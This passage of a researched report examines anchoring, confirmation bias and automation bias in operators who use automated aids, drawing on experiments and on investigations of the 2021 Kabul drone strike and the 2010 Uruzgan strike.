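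Lebiere, Pirolli and colleagues (2013), in *A Functional Model of Sensemaking in a Neurocognitive Architecture*, distinguished anchoring from confirmation bias by the probabilities participants gave. Participants worked through simulated intelligence tasks on a map. In the harder tasks, they divided 100 percent among four groups that might be behind an event, and revised the division as new layers of information appeared. The researchers compared the answers with the division that Bayes' rule would give. They counted probabilities that were too nearly equal as anchoring on the original state of not knowing, and probabilities that were too concentrated as confirmation bias.

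Suppose all four groups start at 25 percent and a new layer makes one of them twice as likely as each of the others. The correct division is 40, 20, 20 and 20. An answer of 31, 23, 23 and 23 would count as anchoring, and 61, 13, 13 and 13 as confirmation bias.

This rule works because everyone starts undecided. But the drone crew with the white car started at 80 percent and stopped at 67 when it should have reached 50. Its final belief is too peaked, so the rule would call this confirmation bias even if the crew had only adjusted too little. For analysts who begin with a label, it seems more informative to test whether they also underuse supporting evidence.

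Lebiere and colleagues also built a computer model of the task, using a general theory of human memory and learning. They did not program the two biases into the model, but it reproduced their presence and size in two groups of participants. This suggests that ordinary limits of memory and strategy could be enough to produce the biases, without any wish to be right.

There is little direct evidence on anchoring in drone and vehicle tasks. The only evidence from the flight simulator study of false satellite positions is its unvalidated codes. No published experiment seems to have given two groups of drone operators different first readouts of the same object and compared their estimates, though one would be fairly cheap to run. The closest recent measurements come from medicine.

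### Pathologists and a computer's estimate

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, measured automation bias and anchoring separately in the same people. Their 28 participants were medical staff who examine tissue samples, most with more than 15 years of experience. They did not work with drones or cars, but they read unclear images next to a computer's answer, as image analysts increasingly do.

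Each participant estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. Two weeks later, they repeated the task on the same images with an AI system's prediction on the screen. In both rounds, half the images came with a ten-second countdown. The AI system was real, and was very accurate on about half the images but made substantial errors on the others.

The researchers counted automation bias using a threshold of 25 percent tumour cells, the minimum needed for one type of DNA test. A case counted if the participant's own estimate was on the correct side of the threshold, the AI's was on the wrong side, and the participant then switched to the AI's side. This happened in 38 of 560 judgements, or about 7 percent. Correct advice fixed a participant's mistake 29 times. So participants who switched sides to agree with the AI were wrong more often than right, although estimates moved closer to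 the true percentage on average.

The 7 percent probably understates the danger of a wrong prediction, because the 560 judgements include those in which the AI was right and could not have misled anyone. It could also overstate the AI's influence, because people who estimate the same image twice will sometimes cross the threshold by chance. No group did both rounds without the AI, so the rate of chance crossings is unknown.

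To measure anchoring, the researchers calculated how much weight participants' final estimates gave to their own earlier estimates (0.55) and to the AI's prediction (0.44). The AI's weight was 0.41 without the countdown and 0.48 with it. There were 19 cases of automation bias in each condition, but the average error in those cases grew from about 19 percentage points without the countdown to 28 with it. Time pressure seems to have made participants rely a little more on the AI's prediction, which made their errors larger when that prediction was wrong.

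The weight of 0.44 measures something different from the anchoring index of 0.4 in the range example, because every participant saw the same prediction for a given image and there was no second group with a different anchor. A participant who never saw the AI's prediction would still have tended to land near it whenever both were close to the truth, and the calculation would have attributed part of that agreement to the AI. The prediction's true weight was therefore probably less than 0.44.

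It is also unclear how much of the AI's influence was a mistake. Rosbach and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that giving independent, well-meant advice 50 percent weight is generally rational, and their participants gave the AI's advice slightly less. A further analysis provides better evidence of bias, because the AI still influenced participants on images where its advice was poor, though less strongly. Participants with more experience relied on it less. The study is useful evidence of how people weigh a machine's advice against their own judgement, but only a rough guide to how much a first readout will influence a drone operator.

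### First impressions of reliability

Early experience of a system can influence how people use it, at least over a single session. In *Anchoring Bias Affects Mental Model Formation and User Reliance in Explainable AI* (Nourani, Roy and colleagues, 2021), university students searched 30 cooking videos to check whether kitchen staff were following rules, such as cutting carrots only on rectangular boards. They used software that recognised actions and objects, and it was good at finding some things, such as carrots, but bad at finding others, such as pineapples. The 110 students whose results counted all checked the same rules, but some began with rules that showed the software's strengths and others with rules that exposed its weaknesses.

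Students who saw the software's strengths first made more mistakes than those who saw its weaknesses first, but the second group underestimated how well the software recognised the things it was good at. Showing students why the software had matched a video did not remove either effect. It made them more confident in their predictions of what the software would do, but these were no more accurate and only slightly better than guessing.

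Nourani and colleagues conclude that a good first impression led students to rely too much on the software. That is plausible, but the effect was modest, with the order explaining about 6 percent of the variation in errors. Some of the difference could also be due to tiredness, because students who started with the weaknesses met the hardest rules and checked the unreliable results while they were fresh, while the others reached them near the end of a roughly 20-minute task.

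Two larger experiments by Pesenti, Bogani and colleagues, reported in *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-based Interaction*, found a much smaller effect. They tested 713 people in all on a task closer to image analysis. Participants saw blurred photographs in which a computer had supposedly drawn a box around a face, and had six seconds to confirm the box or move it. In the first experiment, the boxes were right 60 percent of the time overall for everyone, but halfway through, accuracy rose from 40 to 80 percent for some people and fell from 80 to 40 percent for others.

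The order of the failures mattered only slightly. When the computer's box was wrong and the face was hard to find, people who had met most of the failures early were a little more willing to overrule the computer. Their own boxes overlapped the computer's by 19 percent on average, compared with 24 percent in the other groups. But all the groups rated the computer's accuracy and trustworthiness almost the same afterwards. If operators respond similarly, asking them how much they trusted a system will not show whether a first impression affected what they did.

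In the second experiment, participants completed one session with a computer that was 40, 60 or 80 percent accurate, were told that it had received an update, and then all did the same second session. Their earlier experience did not significantly affect how often they agreed with the computer. Pesenti and colleagues suggest that people may reset their expectations when they hear that a system has changed. It is less clear whether drivers do the same after a software update, because their first impression may be based on months of uneventful driving, while these participants had seen 40 photographs.

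## Automation bias and the effect of false alarms

Automation bias means using a system's output in place of one's own search for and weighing of evidence. It can occur even when the operator has no prior belief to defend and no estimate for a first number to distort. Suppose software on a drone's video feed labels an object a man is carrying "rifle, 90 percent". An operator who accepts the label without studying the object shows automation bias. An operator who studies it, thinks the software is too confident and settles on 80 percent when the picture justifies only 50 has anchored on the software's figure. An operator who was already sure the man was armed and takes his shadow for a second weapon shows confirmation bias, which could occur without the label.

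Automation bias requires a machine, whereas confirmation bias may start from the operator's own belief, and an anchor can come from a briefing, a colleague or even a random number. The three errors still overlap, because a label that a crew accepts from the software can become the crew's own firm belief within minutes.

Psychologists divide the resulting mistakes into omission errors and commission errors. In an omission error, the operator misses a problem because the system did not report it. For instance, a pilot who no longer habitually checks the oil pressure gauge misses a fall in pressure that the engine monitor does not report. In a commission error, the operator follows a wrong readout despite available evidence against it, as the airline pilots did when they shut down a healthy engine because of a false fire message.

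### Eighty students and an imperfect aid

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured both errors in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999). Each of their 80 students completed eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes. The students used a joystick to keep a symbol for their aircraft lined up with a moving target. They also had to press the right button whenever a gauge went into the red or the aircraft passed a marker on a map. Half the students had a computer aid that announced these events and recommended a response. The researchers told this half that the gauges and the map were always correct but that the aid could be wrong.

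The aid failed on 12 of the 100 events. It gave no prompt on six, and students using it missed 41 percent of those events, compared with 3 percent for students without an aid. On the other six, the aid gave an instruction that the gauges or the map contradicted, and students followed the instruction 65 percent of the time. Aviation Today reported these percentages and said they should "set off alarm bells" about the design of modern cockpits.

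The two groups' omission errors can be compared directly, because both groups faced identical events and only the aid differed. The 65 percent figure has no such comparison, because the group without the aid had no aid instructions to follow. Both figures cover only the events on which the aid failed. According to Skitka's report for NASA, the students with the aid did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for the others.

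The figures in the same report imply that students using the aid gave about 11 more correct responses on the 88 events it handled properly and about 6 fewer on the 12 it got wrong. The aid therefore helped overall unless the mistakes it introduced were more than about 1.8 times as serious as the ones it prevented. A false fire message could easily exceed that ratio, but a missed radio call at a marker probably wouldn't.

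The students underestimated the aid. On average they guessed that it announced about 81 percent of events, when it actually announced 94 percent, so it is hard to blame their errors on too much faith in computers. They may have found it easier to wait for the next announcement than to keep watching four gauges. Students who thought the aid gave more wrong instructions tended to make fewer errors. Their distrust may have made them more careful, or they may have counted more of the aid's mistakes because they caught more of them.

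Skitka also tested whether a second person helps, which matters for drones that have both a pilot and a sensor operator. In an experiment with 144 students, 48 worked alone and the rest in pairs. The pairs made about as many omission and commission errors as the students working alone. However, the second student in each pair also had to solve multiplication problems, which represented a co-pilot's other duties, so a colleague whose only job was to check the aid might have done better.

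### How a wrong readout gets through

Operators can make a commission error by cutting a search short or by discounting information that contradicts the system. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) adds that operators may also make one by looking directly at the contradictory information and failing to take it in.

Manzey and colleagues studied commission errors with a simulation of the life-support system in a space capsule. When something broke, an automated aid offered a diagnosis. Participants had to click to see the readings that could confirm or refute it, so the log recorded who had checked. In earlier studies with the same task, between 21 and 75 percent of participants followed a wrong diagnosis. Most of them had not opened all the readings they needed, and only a minority of those who had opened them all made the error.

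These logs help to separate automation bias from confirmation bias. A participant who never opens the readings has accepted the aid's answer instead of looking for evidence. One who opens them and explains away what they show is doing what the drone pilot did with the low oil pressure, except that the belief came from the machine. The second behaviour fits both definitions. It is more useful for an investigator to know whether the operator looked at the readings than to settle which name applies, since the name adds no new information.

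It is less clear whether a system misleads people more when it recommends an action than when it only describes a problem. Manzey and colleagues describe a flight simulator test in which one aid told pilots what kind of ice had formed on the aircraft, while another also recommended a response. Both aids improved pilots' decisions when the aids were right and worsened them when the aids were wrong, but the aid that recommended a response did more damage when it was wrong. In their own experiment with 56 engineering students, Manzey and colleagues found automation bias regardless of how much of the work the aid did.

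In a study reported in 2004 by Mary Cummings, an engineer and former US Navy pilot, participants had to redirect simulated Tomahawk missiles in flight to targets that had just appeared. When the computer recommended a missile, people tended to accept the recommendation even when it was wrong. The task involves time pressure because a missile in flight burns fuel and may soon be unable to reach the new target.

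### Random advice about a strike

The students in the 1999 experiment could check the aid against gauges that were always right, but people who identify targets often have nothing so dependable. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) tested what people do with a machine's advice when they are unsure and cannot check it.

Participants imagined directing a drone over 12 destinations. At each one they saw eight aerial photographs in succession, for about two-thirds of a second each, marked with a symbol for either enemies or civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to recall the symbol and rate their confidence. A robot then agreed or disagreed, and the participant answered again before deciding whether to fire a missile. The researchers had programmed the robot to disagree half the time,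 whether or not the participant was right.

In the first experiment, 135 students reversed 58.3 percent of the identifications that the robot disputed. In the second, 423 people recruited online reversed 67.3 percent. Their decisions on whether to fire went against the first identification in 61.9 percent of disputed cases in the first experiment and 66.7 percent in the second. Almost nobody changed their answer when the robot agreed.

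The robot's appearance made little difference. Students deferred about equally to a life-sized humanoid in the room and to its image on a wall. In the online experiment, participants reversed 67.9 percent of their identifications when the humanoid gave a different answer, and 65.1 percent when the different answer came from a plain machine with a text box, which is much closer to how a drone crew's software would look.

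To see what random advice costs, take a person whose first answers are right 70 percent of the time. The robot disputes half of them, and the person reverses two-thirds of the disputed answers, right or wrong. On the disputed trials, one-third of the right answers survive and two-thirds of the wrong ones become right:

0.70 × 1/3 + 0.30 × 2/3 = 0.43.

On the other trials accuracy stays at 0.70, so over the whole task it falls to:

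(0.70 + 0.43) / 2 = 0.57.

Holbrook and colleagues reported that accuracy fell from 72.1 to 53.8 percent in the first experiment and from 65.0 to 41.3 percent in the second. The lower figures cover only the trials on which the robot disagreed, so they should be compared with 0.43, not 0.57. If accuracy held steady when the robot agreed, the loss over all trials was about 9 points in the first experiment and 12 in the second.

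The students in the first experiment did better than this arithmetic predicts, because they were more likely to reverse their first answer when it was wrong. They seem to have had some sense of when they were guessing. The online participants showed the same tendency, so their final accuracy of 41.3 percent is puzzling. If they had started at 65 percent accuracy and reversed 67.3 percent of their answers at random, they should have ended at about 45 percent, and reversing wrong answers more often should have put them higher still. Their first answers on the disputed trials may have been less accurate than their first answers overall.

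Holbrook and colleagues call this overtrust, and point out that a participant might have concluded from so much disagreement that the robot was faulty. But that would have been hard to do. A person who is right 70 percent of the time and a robot that is right 90 percent of the time disagree whenever exactly one of them is right:

0.70 × 0.10 + 0.30 × 0.90 = 0.34.

An excellent robot would therefore have disagreed about four times in 12, and the random one disagreed six times. Few people would notice the difference, and the participants never learned which answers were correct. The online participants rated the robot's ability at the task 3.8 out of 5 and their own 2.9. Changing a doubtful answer is sensible for someone who believes the robot is better at the task. But that belief was mistaken, and the participants had little evidence for it beyond the robot's own account of what it could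 do. The robot had also told them it could make mistakes.

The results fit the definition of automation bias only loosely, since the screen showed no contrary evidence for participants to neglect. They do count against anchoring on a first interpretation, because participants gave their own answer before hearing the robot's, and anyone anchored on that answer would be expected to keep it. Because the advice never came from a human, the experiments can't show whether participants deferred to the robot because it was a machine or would have deferred to anyone.

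### Cadets and civilians

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 civilians from nine countries who were 25 or younger and had attended university. Everyone classified ten aircraft as friendly or enemy from the shape of the wings and tail, with seven or ten seconds for each. After most answers, they received a recommendation from either an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer. The recommendations were right half the time.

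Kahn and colleagues report two sets of switching rates. In the tables that describe the two samples, civilians changed 23 percent of the identifications on which they received advice, and cadets changed 14 percent. In the comparison of different kinds of advice, the average switching rates are 11.6 and 6.5 percent. The paper does not explain why the second set is only about half as high.

Both pairs of rates are far below the 58 and 67 percent in the robot experiments, but they aren't directly comparable. Holbrook and colleagues counted only disputed answers, while the rates from Kahn and colleagues include advice that agreed with the participant, which gives almost nobody a reason to switch. When a question has two possible answers, advice that is right half the time will disagree with half of anyone's answers, however accurate those answers are. If people switched only after disagreement,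 civilians reversed about 46 percent of disputed answers and cadets 28 percent using the higher pair of rates, or 23 and 13 percent using the lower pair. All of these figures are below those in the robot experiments, but at 46 percent the civilians were not very far behind Holbrook's students.

The tasks probably explain much of the remaining difference. In the easier trials, people could see an aircraft's features clearly enough to match them against a guide, whereas Holbrook's participants had only a fading memory of a symbol. Those participants' average confidence before the robot spoke was about 55 on a scale from 0 to 100, and those who switched to the robot's answer had been less confident than those who kept their own.

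On those easier trials, Kahn and colleagues also measured how often people switched to a wrong answer because the AI recommended it. Civilians did so in 9.0 percent of all trials with AI advice, whether right or wrong, and cadets in 3.9 percent. When the advice was wrong, the rates estimated with a statistical model were 18.2 percent for civilians and 8.3 percent for cadets. Both are far below the 65 percent in the 1999 experiment. The students in that experiment were busy with a joystick when the aid gave its advice and had not yet committed to an answer, so they had less reason to resist it.

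Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education made the cadets more discerning, but accept that their study cannot prove it. The cadets may simply have been better at recognising aircraft. In five practice rounds they were right 77 percent of the time, compared with 52 percent for the civilians, who were close to chance and so had more reason to take advice. The cadets still did better after the model adjusted for practice scores, but five rounds is a rough measure of skill. The groups also took the survey at different times, the civilians in 2022 and the cadets in 2025.

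The cadets paid more attention than the civilians to what the researchers told them about the adviser. They switched 8.5 percent of the time when told it had been extensively tested and 4.6 percent when told it was still being tested, while the civilians switched about equally often in both cases. Kahn and colleagues treat this as better calibration. The cadets' response to the descriptions was reasonable, but it could not have helped them here because the advice was equally unreliable in both cases.

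Civilians switched 12.1 percent of the time when the advice came from an AI and 11.1 percent when it came from a human analyst. Cadets switched 6.5 and 6.1 percent of the time, respectively. Neither difference was statistically significant. Much of what looks like automation bias in this kind of experiment may therefore be a general willingness to take advice, and the robot experiments could well have produced similar numbers with a person in the robot's place.

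Kahn and colleagues also looked for the opposite error, which they call algorithm aversion, and counted it in about 45 percent of the easier AI trials in both groups. That figure is probably far too high, because they counted people as following advice only if they switched to it. They included 1,592 civilian trials, about as many as the design would produce if every easier trial with AI advice were counted (702 people, five easier trials each, AI advice on four-ninths of them, or 1,560). Those trials must then include some in which people were right from the start and the advice agreed with them. Recording these people as rejecting the advice makes trust look much lower than it was.

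### When most alarms are false

Alarms show more clearly how people can come to trust a system too little. Imagine a drone whose engine develops a fault in 1 of every 1,000 flying hours. Its alarm detects 99 percent of faults and goes off falsely in 2 percent of the hours without one. Over 100,000 hours there will be 100 faults, and the alarm will announce 99 of them. There will also be 99,900 hours without a fault, and 2 percent of those is 1,998 false alarms:

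99 / (99 + 1,998) = 4.7 percent.

Fewer than one alarm in 20 is real, even if the manufacturer describes the system as 99 percent sensitive. The chance that 20 alarms in a row are all false is about 38 percent. Many operators will therefore hear only false alarms for a long time, even though the equipment is working as designed.

The false-alarm effect means responding less, or more slowly, to warnings because many earlier ones were false. Some of this is sensible. After this alarm alone, the chance of a fault is 4.7 percent, just below the 5 percent at which the pilot in the first oil temperature example should turn back. But that is still 47 times the chance before the alarm, and a drop in oil pressure that is as strong a sign of a fault as the one in that example would raise it to 33 percent. Flying on after a quick check can be a good decision. The danger is that a pilot who has silenced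 the alarm 20 times stops checking.

Designers can make the alarm less sensitive, but it will then usually miss more faults. Suppose the new setting cuts false alarms from 2 percent of hours to 0.2 percent, and detection from 99 percent of faults to 90 percent. Now 31 percent of alarms are real, so pilots have much better reason to act on them. They also have less reason to relax when the alarm is silent, because it misses 10 of every 100 faults.

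Researchers distinguish compliance, which is responding when an alarm goes off, from reliance, which is carrying on with other work while it is silent. Stephen Dixon and Christopher Wickens applied the distinction to simulated drone flights in 2006. In their model, false alarms mainly reduce compliance, while missed faults mainly reduce reliance. In automation bias, omission errors come from relying too much on a silent system, and commission errors come from complying too readily with a wrong message.

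False alarms are usually more noticeable than misses because they interrupt people, while a miss may go undetected. This could explain why the two affect behaviour differently. Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026), in *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors in a simulated drone*, tested this idea by making both kinds of error equally noticeable. Their 68 participants monitored a simulated drone using a collision avoidance aid that tended either to miss hazards or to give false alarms. Trust fell by a similar amount with both kinds of error. Participants still complied more with the aid that missed hazards and relied more on the one that gave false alarms, as the model predicts.

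These participants seem to have understood what each aid was good for. An alarm from an aid that rarely gives false alarms probably means something is there, and silence from an aid that reacts to everything probably means the way is clear. As in the experiments with blurred photographs, trust ratings did not predict how people would act. Two operators could give the same rating and make opposite mistakes, one by ignoring alarms and the other by constantly checking a system that had missed nothing.

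An Army study with real drone operators encountered the limits of such ratings. *Designing a Trust Manipulation for Unmanned Aerial Systems* (Wilson, Long and colleagues, 2022) recruited 22 soldiers who flew the Shadow or the Gray Eagle, two of the Army's larger drones. Each spent an hour in a simulator searching a busy civilian area for an important target. They also had to confirm or deny sightings of armoured personnel carriers from an automated aid, which was 90 percent accurate for half of the operators and 70 percent accurate for the rest.

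The groups did not differ on either of two standard questionnaires about trust, but the operators with the better aid agreed more strongly that, when uncertain, they believed the system rather than themselves. The most tired operators also appeared to distinguish most sharply between a good aid and a poor one. But this result rests on dividing 22 people into six combinations of accuracy and tiredness, with an average of fewer than four in each. The pandemic had kept the researchers from reaching their planned 34 participants, and everyone took part in the evening after a working day of 12 hours or more. Although the researchers recorded how often operators clicked on the aid's suggested targets, their published results cover only the questionnaires, so they can't show whether a threefold difference in false alerts changed what the operators did.

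Wilson and colleagues also give an example of under-trust unrelated to alarms. The Shadow can land itself very reliably, yet some operators choose to land it manually, which involves a long checklist and more chances to make a mistake. They may distrust the automatic landing, or they may want practice in case it fails. Wilson and colleagues give no figures that would help decide between these explanations.

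### The Patriot and the Vincennes

Both kinds of misplaced trust have been blamed for military disasters. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado in March and a US Navy F/A-18 in April, killing three airmen. The Patriot system had classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radar. The crew believed they were the target, had about a minute to decide, and fired.

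This looks like a commission error, but the definition requires that contrary evidence was available, and the crew had little of it. The Tornado's equipment for identifying itself as friendly had probably failed. The battery's own communications equipment had not yet arrived, so the crew could not see what else was flying nearby. The British inquiry found that the crew's training had focused on recognising threats in general, not on spotting false alarms. The crew accepted a wrong readout, but they may not have had a quick way to check it. Wilson and colleagues cite an analysis of the Patriot shootdowns that concluded that complex technology makes the operator's expertise more important. That fits the Tornado case, where only someone who knew the system's weaknesses would have had a reason to doubt it.

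In Kahn and colleagues' account, the crew of the Vincennes made the opposite mistake with the Iranian airliner. They write that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected this and substituted their own judgement. The account is a single sentence that relies on an earlier report, and it may overstate what the system got right. The Defense Department's finding about the airliner's climb shows only that the ship's data had the correct altitude, not that the system had identified the aircraft as civilian. A crew that misread the altitude did not necessarily see a correct identification and reject it.

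In either version, automation bias cannot explain the shootdown, because the crew acted against the system's output. The false-alarm effect also fits poorly, since neither account describes earlier false readouts that might have led the crew to doubt the system. The crew's expectation of attack, and their failure to revise it when the data contradicted it, explain the shootdown better. Telling operators to trust the computer more might have saved the airliner, but it would not have protected the Tornado's crew.

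### Telling the explanations apart

Several of these explanations often fit a single bad decision. They differ more in what they predict about the operator's other decisions, or about what would have happened with a different readout. An investigator may be able to check some of these predictions against logs and recordings, but others require an experiment.

| Explanation | What one would expect to observe |
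|---|---|
| Confirmation bias | The operator gives full weight to cues that fit the current belief and too little to cues against it, whether the belief came from a person or a machine. |
| Anchoring | A different first value or label leads to a different final judgement, and the operator underuses later evidence in both directions. |
| Automation bias: omission error | The operator misses problems that the system fails to report, but catches the same problems when working without it. |
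| Automation bias: commission error | The operator follows a wrong readout without opening the sources that contradict it, or opens them and sides with the system. |
| False-alarm effect | The operator responds less or later to all alarms of that type, including those that fit the current belief, and responds better once false alarms become rare. |
| Inattention | The operator misses cues whatever they mean and wherever they come from, especially when busy with another task. |
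| Reasonable judgement | The operator had grounds for doubting the cue before it appeared, and makes a further check when one is quick and cheap. |

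## Drone strikes and drone crashes

On 29 August 2021, a US drone strike killed ten civilians in Kabul, including seven children. The Air Force's inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, later named confirmation bias as one of the causes. Enough is now public about the strike to check his conclusion step by step and to ask which mistakes had other causes.

### Eight hours in Kabul

Three days earlier, a suicide bomber had killed 13 American service members and at least 170 Afghans at Kabul airport, where US forces were evacuating people. General Kenneth McKenzie, who commanded US forces in the region, described what followed at a press briefing (U.S. Central Command, 2021). In the 36 hours before the strike, commanders received more than 60 reports of imminent threats, some of which conflicted with what the drones were showing. The reports repeatedly mentioned a white Toyota Corolla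 that ISIS-K, the Afghan branch of Islamic State, would use in its next attack. Other intelligence pointed to a compound where ISIS-K was supposedly planning attacks. As many as six Reaper drones watched the compound that morning, while a team in Qatar called a strike cell assessed the evidence.

A white Corolla stopped there at 8:52 a.m. The strike cell was expecting an attacker in such a car at such a place, so it assumed this was the attacker's car and followed it for the rest of the day. The driver was Zemari Ahmadi, an electrical engineer who worked for a California-based aid group. Khan reported in the *New York Times* article *Military Investigation Reveals How the U.S. Botched a Drone Strike in Kabul* (2023) that Ahmadi had gone to his boss's home to collect a laptop.

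The drones showed a man at the compound handing over a laptop bag. Said told reporters that the attackers at the airport had used a computer bag three days earlier, and that the exchange "wasn't lost on people", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The bag therefore seemed to confirm that the car belonged to an attacker.

Khan obtained 66 partly redacted pages of an investigation that Central Command had finished about ten days after the strike, and they give more of the analysts' reasoning. When Ahmadi loaded a package into the boot at a second building, the analysts judged it to be explosives because of its size and how carefully he handled it. They called his route "erratic" and thought it matched ISIS-K's instructions for avoiding security cameras, but he was giving his colleagues lifts.

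At 11:19, three men unloaded bags and jugs at the aid group's office. At about the same time, US forces received intelligence that an ISIS-K cell leader in Kabul was dropping off supplies. The coincidence would have worried anyone who already suspected the car. The Corolla returned to the office at 2:00 p.m., and several men loaded the boot with containers of water, which the analysts again took for explosives. Ahmadi's home had an unreliable water supply, according to Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike*, a critique of Said's findings.

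Ahmadi dropped off his last passenger at 4:39 and backed into a walled courtyard at 4:51, about three kilometres from the airport. The strike cell believed an attack was close. One official later told investigators that the people in the courtyard had seemed to be part of the plot, largely because someone shut the gate right after the car came in and someone was running. New intelligence indicated that the attack would not happen until the next day, but the cell was afraid of losing the car and fired at 4:53.

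The strike cell had reported two men at the scene, one in the car and one beside it. The missile killed Ahmadi, three of his children, his cousin and five other children, one of them two years old, according to the Center for Civilians in Conflict's *Responding to Kabul Strike Investigation, CIVIC Calls for Overdue Changes* (2021).

The belief persisted even after the strike. The missile caused a larger fireball than the team expected, and the first public statement from U.S. Central Command (2021) cited "significant secondary explosions" as a sign of what the car was carrying. Later analysis found that the most likely cause was a propane tank behind the car. Analysts had reported possible civilian casualties within minutes, and within three hours had concluded from the video that at least three children were dead. Three days after the strike, General Mark Milley, the most senior U.S. military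 officer, still called it "righteous".

### Where the reasoning failed

Said interviewed 29 people, 22 of whom had been directly involved. His full report is classified, but the U.S. Air Force's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021), a short public summary, attributes the civilian casualties (CIVCAS) to "execution errors combined with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns". Said found no violation of law and concluded that those involved had sincerely believed they were stopping an attack.

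At his briefing, he argued that the decisive mistake came at the start of the day, when the strike cell connected intelligence that was probably sound to the wrong house and the wrong car. Events the day after the strike give this some support. Attackers fired rockets at the airport from a white Toyota about 200 metres from the compound where the surveillance had begun, so the intelligence seems to have been right about the kind of car and nearly right about the place.

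A calculation with made-up numbers shows how much depended on the compound. Suppose Kabul had 5,000 white Corollas, one of which was the attacker's. The attacker's car had a 50 percent chance of stopping at the compound that morning, and each of the others had a 1 in 1,000 chance. Seeing a white Corolla stop there would multiply the odds that it was the attacker's by 500, raising the probability from 1 in 5,000 to about 9 percent.

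The analysts then see five ambiguous cues, such as the bag, the jugs and the winding route. If each is really 1.5 times as likely with an attacker as with an innocent driver, the chance that the driver is an attacker rises to 43 percent. If the analysts treat each as three times as likely, it rises to 96 percent. But if they had no reason to connect the house with ISIS-K, the same exaggerated cues would leave the chance below 5 percent. In this example, the team becomes nearly certain only if it both has the wrong house and exaggerates the later cues.

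Even 43 percent is too high, because the calculation treats the cues as independent. A man who unloads jugs in the morning is likely to unload jugs in the afternoon, whatever he does for a living, so the second sighting adds little evidence. When most of an eight-hour video repeats one fact, it can seem like more evidence than it is.

The first identification fits anchoring in the loose sense, where a label serves as the starting point. The car became "the white Corolla" at 8:52, and the final judgement kept that label. But to show that the label had this effect, one would want to know how the team would have interpreted the same errands if the car had started somewhere else. McKenzie said that his forces tracked many other people that day, though none as closely. It would be good evidence if the analysts saw bags change hands in those cases and did not find it suspicious, but no one has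 published that information.

Confirmation bias fits the following hours better, because the strike cell seems to have given too much weight to ordinary acts that could fit an attack and little weight to signs that the driver was running errands. The car stopped at a Taliban checkpoint and picked up and dropped off passengers, neither of which is an obvious thing to do with explosives in the boot. The analysts could have had answers to these points, but the released pages, as Khan describes them, contain no sign that anyone raised the points.

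It is less clear whether confirmation bias explains the failure to identify the aid group's office. By McKenzie's timeline, the Corolla spent more than three and a half hours there, nearly half the time that the drones followed it. Finding out who worked in the building would have been a far better test than watching another bag go in. According to Just Security, the strike cell apparently did not know it was an aid office. The cell may have lost interest in who worked there because the car already seemed suspicious, which would be selective search. It may also have had no list of such buildings to consult, in which case the failure happened long before that morning.

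Confirmation bias also does not explain very well how the strike cell responded to last-minute news that the attack had been delayed until the next day. The later attack could still have involved this car, so the news was weak evidence about who Ahmadi was. It mattered because it made waiting less dangerous. The strike cell weighed this against the risk of losing the car. It may have judged that risk badly, but that is a different mistake from discounting evidence against a belief.

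Nor does bias alone explain why nobody in the strike cell saw the children. Said reported that a child was visible on the video two minutes before the launch, but insisted that this was "100 percent not obvious" unless one was looking for it. The operators of a second drone, which Khan reports the CIA was flying, saw children, possibly in the car, moments before the missile hit, but their warning did not reach the strike cell in time. The support teams who operated the drones could pass extra context to the strike cell only through a secure text chat. The strike cell may still have searched less carefully for children because it was sure the courtyard belonged to attackers, and Just Security reasonably asks why nobody was assigned to look for children.

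McKenzie told reporters that it was "not a rushed strike", since the team had watched the car for eight hours, while Said thought the timeline had made careful analysis difficult. Both could be right, because eight hours is long enough to look up an address but too short to learn what Ahmadi did on an ordinary day. A week of video would probably have shown the same stops, passengers and jugs, and made it clear that they were not suspicious.

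The lawyers for the families accept that bias played a part but object to treating the strike as a special case. Hina Shamsi of the American Civil Liberties Union told Khan that military personnel "saw what they wanted to see and not reality". She also asked how many other people the military had similarly killed unjustly. Said had warned reporters several times not to generalise from a "very unique" strike. Shamsi's question seems fair, because personnel could also misread a bag or a water container when there is no collapsing evacuation. Answering it would require records of many other strikes, including those no journalist investigated.

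Her phrase "what they wanted to see" suggests a motive, but confirmation bias can occur without one. Micah Zenko, a political scientist who studies drone strikes, offered another account in The Intercept's *No Accountability in Military Probe of Kabul Drone Strike*. He argued that everyone was primed to look for another car bomb and had little time to judge. Some of that priming was justified, since a bombing had occurred three days before and a rocket attack followed the day after. It was reasonable to think the danger to the airport was high, but that gave the team no reason to think this particular driver was the threat.

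Outsiders can't check how Said separated bias from these other pressures. The pages Khan obtained come from Central Command's earlier inquiry, not Said's, and the witnesses already knew that something had gone wrong when they gave their statements. The evidence for confirmation bias is mainly the number of innocent acts that the analysts read as hostile. They did this for a whole day, which is hard to explain unless the first identification had some influence on them.

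### Uruzgan and the search for a lawful target

An earlier strike left a much better record of how a team can convince itself of a belief. On 21 February 2010, US helicopters destroyed three vehicles in Uruzgan province, Afghanistan, after a Predator drone had followed them for more than three and a half hours. Village elders counted 23 dead, while US investigators counted 15 or 16. All the passengers were civilians. The Army's investigation file contains a 76-page transcript of everything the drone's crew said to each other and over the radio. Holder (2021) used the transcript in *The Compliance Trap and the Protection of Civilians* to study how the team reached its decision.

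A US special forces team and 30 Afghan soldiers and police had landed before dawn near the village of Kohd to look for a Taliban explosives factory. Intercepted radio messages suggested that fighters were gathering to attack them. The crew of a gunship overhead then spotted three vehicles a few miles away, driving towards the village. The controller, the soldier who coordinated the aircraft from the ground, heard about them at 4:54 a.m. and replied that the vehicles were "bad" and that the team would "have to work on trying to get enough to engage".

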